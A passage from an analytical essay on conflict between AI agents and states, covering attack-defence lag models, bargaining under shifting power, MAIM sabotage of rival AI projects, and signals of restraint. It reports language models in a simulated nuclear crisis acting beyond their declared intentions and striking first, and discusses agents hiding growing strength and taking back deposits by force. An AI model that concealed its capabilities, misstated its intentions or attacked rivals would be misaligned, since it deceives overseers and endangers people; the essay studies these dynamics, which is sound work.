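| 10 days | 6 days | 3 days | The attack fails, because the defence is ready on day 9 |
| 10 days | 12 days | 1 day | The attack succeeds before the second agent can start its defence |

In the model, a stronger agent is one that can attack or defend sooner because it has more skill or computing power. If the agents take equally long to develop, the length of that time does not affect the result. The result favours the attacker, because a defender that works just as fast still has to make up the lag.

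When the durations are uncertain, the model gives a probability of success instead. In two of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the defence takes about 3 units of time. If the lag averages 60 units and the attack takes about 6, the attack is almost certain to succeed. If the lag averages 15 and the attack takes about 30, the chance of success is 0.3%.

They think attacks may often be quicker than defences, because a small investment in computer security tends to help attackers more. An attacker and a defender that each find one flaw in a system will probably find different ones, so the attacker can still exploit the one it found. Larger investments can reverse this. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and each side has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw. The attacker then has a 61% chance of finding at least one that the defender has missed. If each side's chance of finding a given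 flaw is 50%, the attacker's chance of finding a missed one rises to 94%. If it is 99%, the attacker's chance falls to 9%. As agents become more capable, attacks could therefore become more dangerous at first and less dangerous later.

An attack that is likely to succeed may still not be worth attempting, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let the agents weigh the value of victory against the value of peace and the penalty for failure. The penalty might be retaliation or the loss of trade with the target. An agent that would be no worse off after a failed attack than at peace should attack whenever it has any chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that agents in the attacker's position would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty.

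The penalty for a failed attack may have to be severe. In one of their examples, the leading agent puts its chance of success at 92% or more. With the earlier values for victory and peace, a failed attack would have to be worth less than −5.25, instead of −0.5, to deter an attacker with a 92% chance. An agent with such a large lead is hard to deter even if it knows exactly how its rival can retaliate.

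Peace is more likely when neither agent knows which of them is ahead. In the first row of the table, the leader's attack succeeds because it comes on day 10 and the other agent can't finish its defence until day 11. The other agent's attack would fail, because its lag delays the attack to day 16 and the leader can finish its defence by day 5. An agent that knew these durations but thought it equally likely to be ahead or behind would estimate its chance of success at no more than 50%, which is below the threshold. It would also risk being attacked while it was preparing its own attack and had no defence, so building a defence would be safer.

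Having more rivals has a similar effect if the attacker must defeat all of them. An agent with an independent 90% chance against each rival has a 73% chance of defeating three and a 66% chance of defeating four. With a threshold of 67%, it would attack three rivals but not four.

### When uncertainty keeps the peace

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend making each AGI less certain of its opponents' capabilities and of its own place in the race. Similarly, a government that doesn't know how advanced a rival's AI is, or how well its own would work in a real conflict, has good reason not to risk everything on a bid for dominance. The danger may be greatest when one side becomes confident of winning, because the other may then take desperate measures.

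In the bargaining model, by contrast, uncertainty about strength is a cause of war. The two views differ mainly in whether the sides can make deals. Suppose A would defeat B 90% of the time, and both know it. If they can make a binding deal, B can concede most of the prize and they need not fight. If they cannot, A attacks, because 90% is above the threshold. A would have left B alone if it had believed the odds were even. Proof of A's strength therefore prevents a fight if the two can make a deal and otherwise causes one.

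Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that their advice depends on ruling out bargains. They doubt that bargains would hold between AGIs, because the leading AGI could accept a concession and then attack anyway, so the other would have no reason to concede anything. However, Goldstein does allow for bargains in his paper on war between AI and humanity.

Secrecy is a risky way to keep the peace, because it may leave agents falsely confident rather than unsure. Two agents that know nothing about each other may both put their chances of winning at 50% and hold back. But if each has private evidence in its own favour, both may put their chances at 70%, and both will want to attack.

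The bargaining model is the better guide for most commercial disputes, because a court can enforce a settlement between two firms and punish an agent that breaks it. The argument for leaving agents uncertain is stronger when an attack could disable whoever would enforce the agreement, or when the attacker could avoid being identified.

### When strength changes quickly

Deterrence depends on estimates of strength, and a single upgrade can make them wrong. If tests show that a rival's model breaks through an agent's defences in only 10% of attempts, far below the threshold of 67%, the agent can reasonably conclude that it is safe.

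If the rival's operator then switches to a newer model that succeeds in 80% of attempts, an attack becomes worthwhile. An agent that still relies on the old tests will underestimate how strong its defences or how harsh its threat of retaliation must be.

Even agents that keep their estimates up to date may fight because of what they expect to happen next. Goldstein explains this with two rounds of bargaining, in which the winner of a fight in the first round also gets the benefits of the second. Suppose A and B dispute one prize worth 1 today and another tomorrow, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A has a 70% chance of winning both prizes by fighting today, so an attack is worth

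2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3

If A's chance of winning a fight will be 30% tomorrow, B will concede at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 of tomorrow's prize. B can still keep the peace by giving A all of today's prize, because 1 + 0.4 is more than the 1.3 A expects from attacking today. But if A's chance will fall to 10%, A can expect at most 1.2 from peace, so it attacks today, even though both sides know the odds exactly. B would like to promise A more of tomorrow's prize but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

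Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining strength as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps as the systems help improve themselves. Some abilities may appear suddenly. He cites research suggesting that rational rivals can often reach a bargain when power changes gradually, but that sudden changes are more dangerous. Examples of sudden changes that raised the risk of war include Iraq's nuclear programme and Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904. A fast change also leaves the declining side less time to find allies or build its own strength.

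Goldstein discusses a conflict in which AI rises and humanity declines. Between AI agents, either side could suddenly become stronger, though an upgrade to a model they both use might leave the balance unchanged. The risk is greater when one operator has early access to a new model or can afford far more copies.

Some settlements change the balance of power. In Goldstein's example, an AI system wants the right to improve itself, and even a limited right would make it stronger in later negotiations. Computing time can have the same effect. If the firms in the data-centre dispute would use the month to train better agents, the way they divide it also affects who would win their next dispute.

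An agent that expects to become stronger has a reason to hide this, because a rival that finds out may attack early. But if rivals expect rising agents to hide their progress, silence will not reassure them. Suppose a rival attacks early if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that an agent is secretly gaining strength. If 35% of silent agents are doing so and the rival cannot tell which, it attacks all of them, including the 65% that are not gaining strength.

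### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other and copies of themselves in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, declared what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had declared. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and more aggressive actions generally gained territory.

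Claude's and GPT-5.2's declarations matched their actions 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for Gemini's. Claude's actions matched its declarations 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had declared 60% to 70% of the time. Its opponents could see its record but failed to adapt to this pattern.

After a nuclear threat or attack, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. In the few cases where deterrence succeeded, the side making the threat had already shown that it would act.

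Payne infers from one game that credibility can encourage aggression. In that game, Claude played a copy of itself, and each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and their game lasted the full 40 turns without a nuclear strike. The two games used different scenarios. The Claude pair played a rising power and a declining power, and the rising side was told in its instructions that its opportunity might not come again. Because each pair played only one game, the different scenarios could explain the different outcomes just as well as the different models could.

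GPT-5.2's games show more clearly why credibility doesn't always deter. In games with no deadline, its opponents believed it would do as it said, but it usually promised restraint. It lost all four of those games against other models, despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Its record of restraint under one set of conditions was a poor guide to its behavior under another. In two of the games with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's history of restraint or empty threats shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack.

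These results concern intentions and resolve more than capability. The models knew roughly how strong each side was, so they had little opportunity to bluff about their forces or hide them. They had to guess whether the opponent would use its forces. Opponents also saw each declaration only after choosing their own action for the turn, so a declaration could build a reputation but could not stop an attack planned for that turn.

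The game may have encouraged escalation. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, but the rules rewarded territory, and the instructions gave each leader a personality and a stake in the crisis. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how deterrence between agents can fail than of how often it would fail.

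### Deterring a rival's AI project

States may try to deter each other from building dominant AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

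The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, however, sabotage is meant to stop an AI project rather than punish the use of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that something like MAIM already exists, because AI projects are hard to protect. An underground data centre, for example, could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

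In the lag, attack and defence model, the leader attacks before the other agent is ready. Under MAIM, the states that are behind attack before the leader finishes its project. A powerful army usually discourages attack, but a project that appears close to success makes one more likely, so the leader has a reason to make its project look less advanced than it is.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that states could not judge each other's progress well enough for MAIM to be stable. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials and AI developers in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Progress could also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or spread over too many laboratories. A state might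 publish false information to make its project look less advanced, which Arnold considers a rational way to avoid sabotage.

A state that misses a rival's breakthrough may lose its chance to respond, while one that mistakes a new cloud-computing service for a bid for dominance may start a needless conflict. Suppose 10 out of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and spies correctly flag 9 of them but also flag 18 of the 90 ordinary projects. If ignoring a real threat harms a state five times as much as sabotaging an ordinary project, the state does better by sabotaging every flagged project than by ignoring them all, even though it would attack two ordinary projects for every real threat.

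Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that AI systems might eventually inspect a project and report only whether it complied with agreed limits. Arnold replies that such AI inspectors may not exist until it is too late. MAIM can also remain stable despite some errors if states sabotage projects only in mild, reversible ways until the evidence is clear, but a state that fears a sudden breakthrough may be unwilling to wait.

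An upgrade to an AI agent would be harder to sabotage in time than a new data centre. A large data centre takes years to build and is visible from space, but an operator can give an agent a better model or a larger computing budget within minutes. A rival might have no time between noticing the change and facing its effects. It would then have to rely on inspections agreed in advance, or threaten to respond to an attack rather than to the upgrade.

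### Showing restraint as well as strength

A demonstration of strength can deter a rival and alarm it at the same time. The status quo is worth less to a rival that expects the stronger agent to turn on it later. Suppose being dominated would be as bad for the rival as a failed attack, −0.5, and that d is its estimate of the chance that this will happen if it keeps the peace. The rival then attacks when its chance of success is above

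2/3 × (1 − d)

An agent might demonstrate a powerful new ability that will be ready in a month. The demonstration might lower its rival's estimate of success from 70% to 50%, which would deter an attack if d were zero. But if the rival now sees a 50% chance of being dominated, the threshold for attacking falls to 33%, and it attacks before the ability is ready. To deter it, the agent would also have to bring d below 25%.

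In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue that preventive war over AI is especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might make such a promise, and finds that some common ways of proving a claim do not work for promises of restraint.

A sacrifice made to signal restraint, for example, does not separate restrained agents from aggressive ones. Suppose an early attack would leave the stronger agent with a payoff of −0.5. If it avoids the attack, a restrained agent gets 0.5 from peace, while an aggressive agent gets 1 by waiting and then dominating its rival. The restrained agent would therefore sacrifice up to 1 to avoid the attack, and the aggressive one up to 1.5, so an aggressive agent would match any sacrifice a restrained one would make. This is the opposite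 of Spence's job market, where less productive applicants find the signal harder to acquire.

A deposit that the agent would lose only by attacking works better. If the deposit is larger than 0.5, even the aggressive agent does better by keeping the peace, so the rival doesn't need to know which type it faces. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could place some of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Similarly, an agent's operator could run part of the agent's system on a neutral provider's computers, and the provider would shut that part down if the agent attacked.

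The deposit has to grow with the agent's power. If domination became worth 10 instead of 1, the deposit would have to be larger than 9.5, and an agent that powerful might be able to take the deposit back by force. *Demonstrating Restraint* also considers building systems that cannot make a first strike at all. This would remove the need for a deposit, but rivals would have to confirm that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere, which is difficult for the same reason as proving that an agent has no hidden copies.

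Some signals of restraint may reveal strength. If a government announced new limits on weapons designed by AI, its rivals might conclude that it was about to have such weapons. An AI agent that suddenly offered not to use a certain kind of cyberattack could give the same impression. The offer would be more reassuring if the agent made it before it could carry out such an attack, or if every agent on a platform had to accept the same limit.

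Uncertainty about an agent's future power can make it easier to reassure a rival. If the rival is sure the agent will gain overwhelming power, and thinks there is a 50% chance it would abuse that power, the rival puts d at 50%. If the rival also thinks there is only a 50% chance that the agent will gain the power at all, d falls to 25% and the attack threshold rises from 33% to 50%. An agent that proved it was about to become overwhelmingly strong would remove this doubt, and would then need much better evidence of restraint to reassure the rival.

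Evidence of restraint can also go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a state's intentions may change when its leaders do, or when it gains power it has never had before, and suggests regular diplomacy as a partial remedy. An operator can change an AI agent's aims much faster by rewriting its instructions or replacing its model. A deposit would still discourage attacks after the change if the new agent or its operator cared about losing it, but a record of peaceful behaviour would show only how the previous agent acted.
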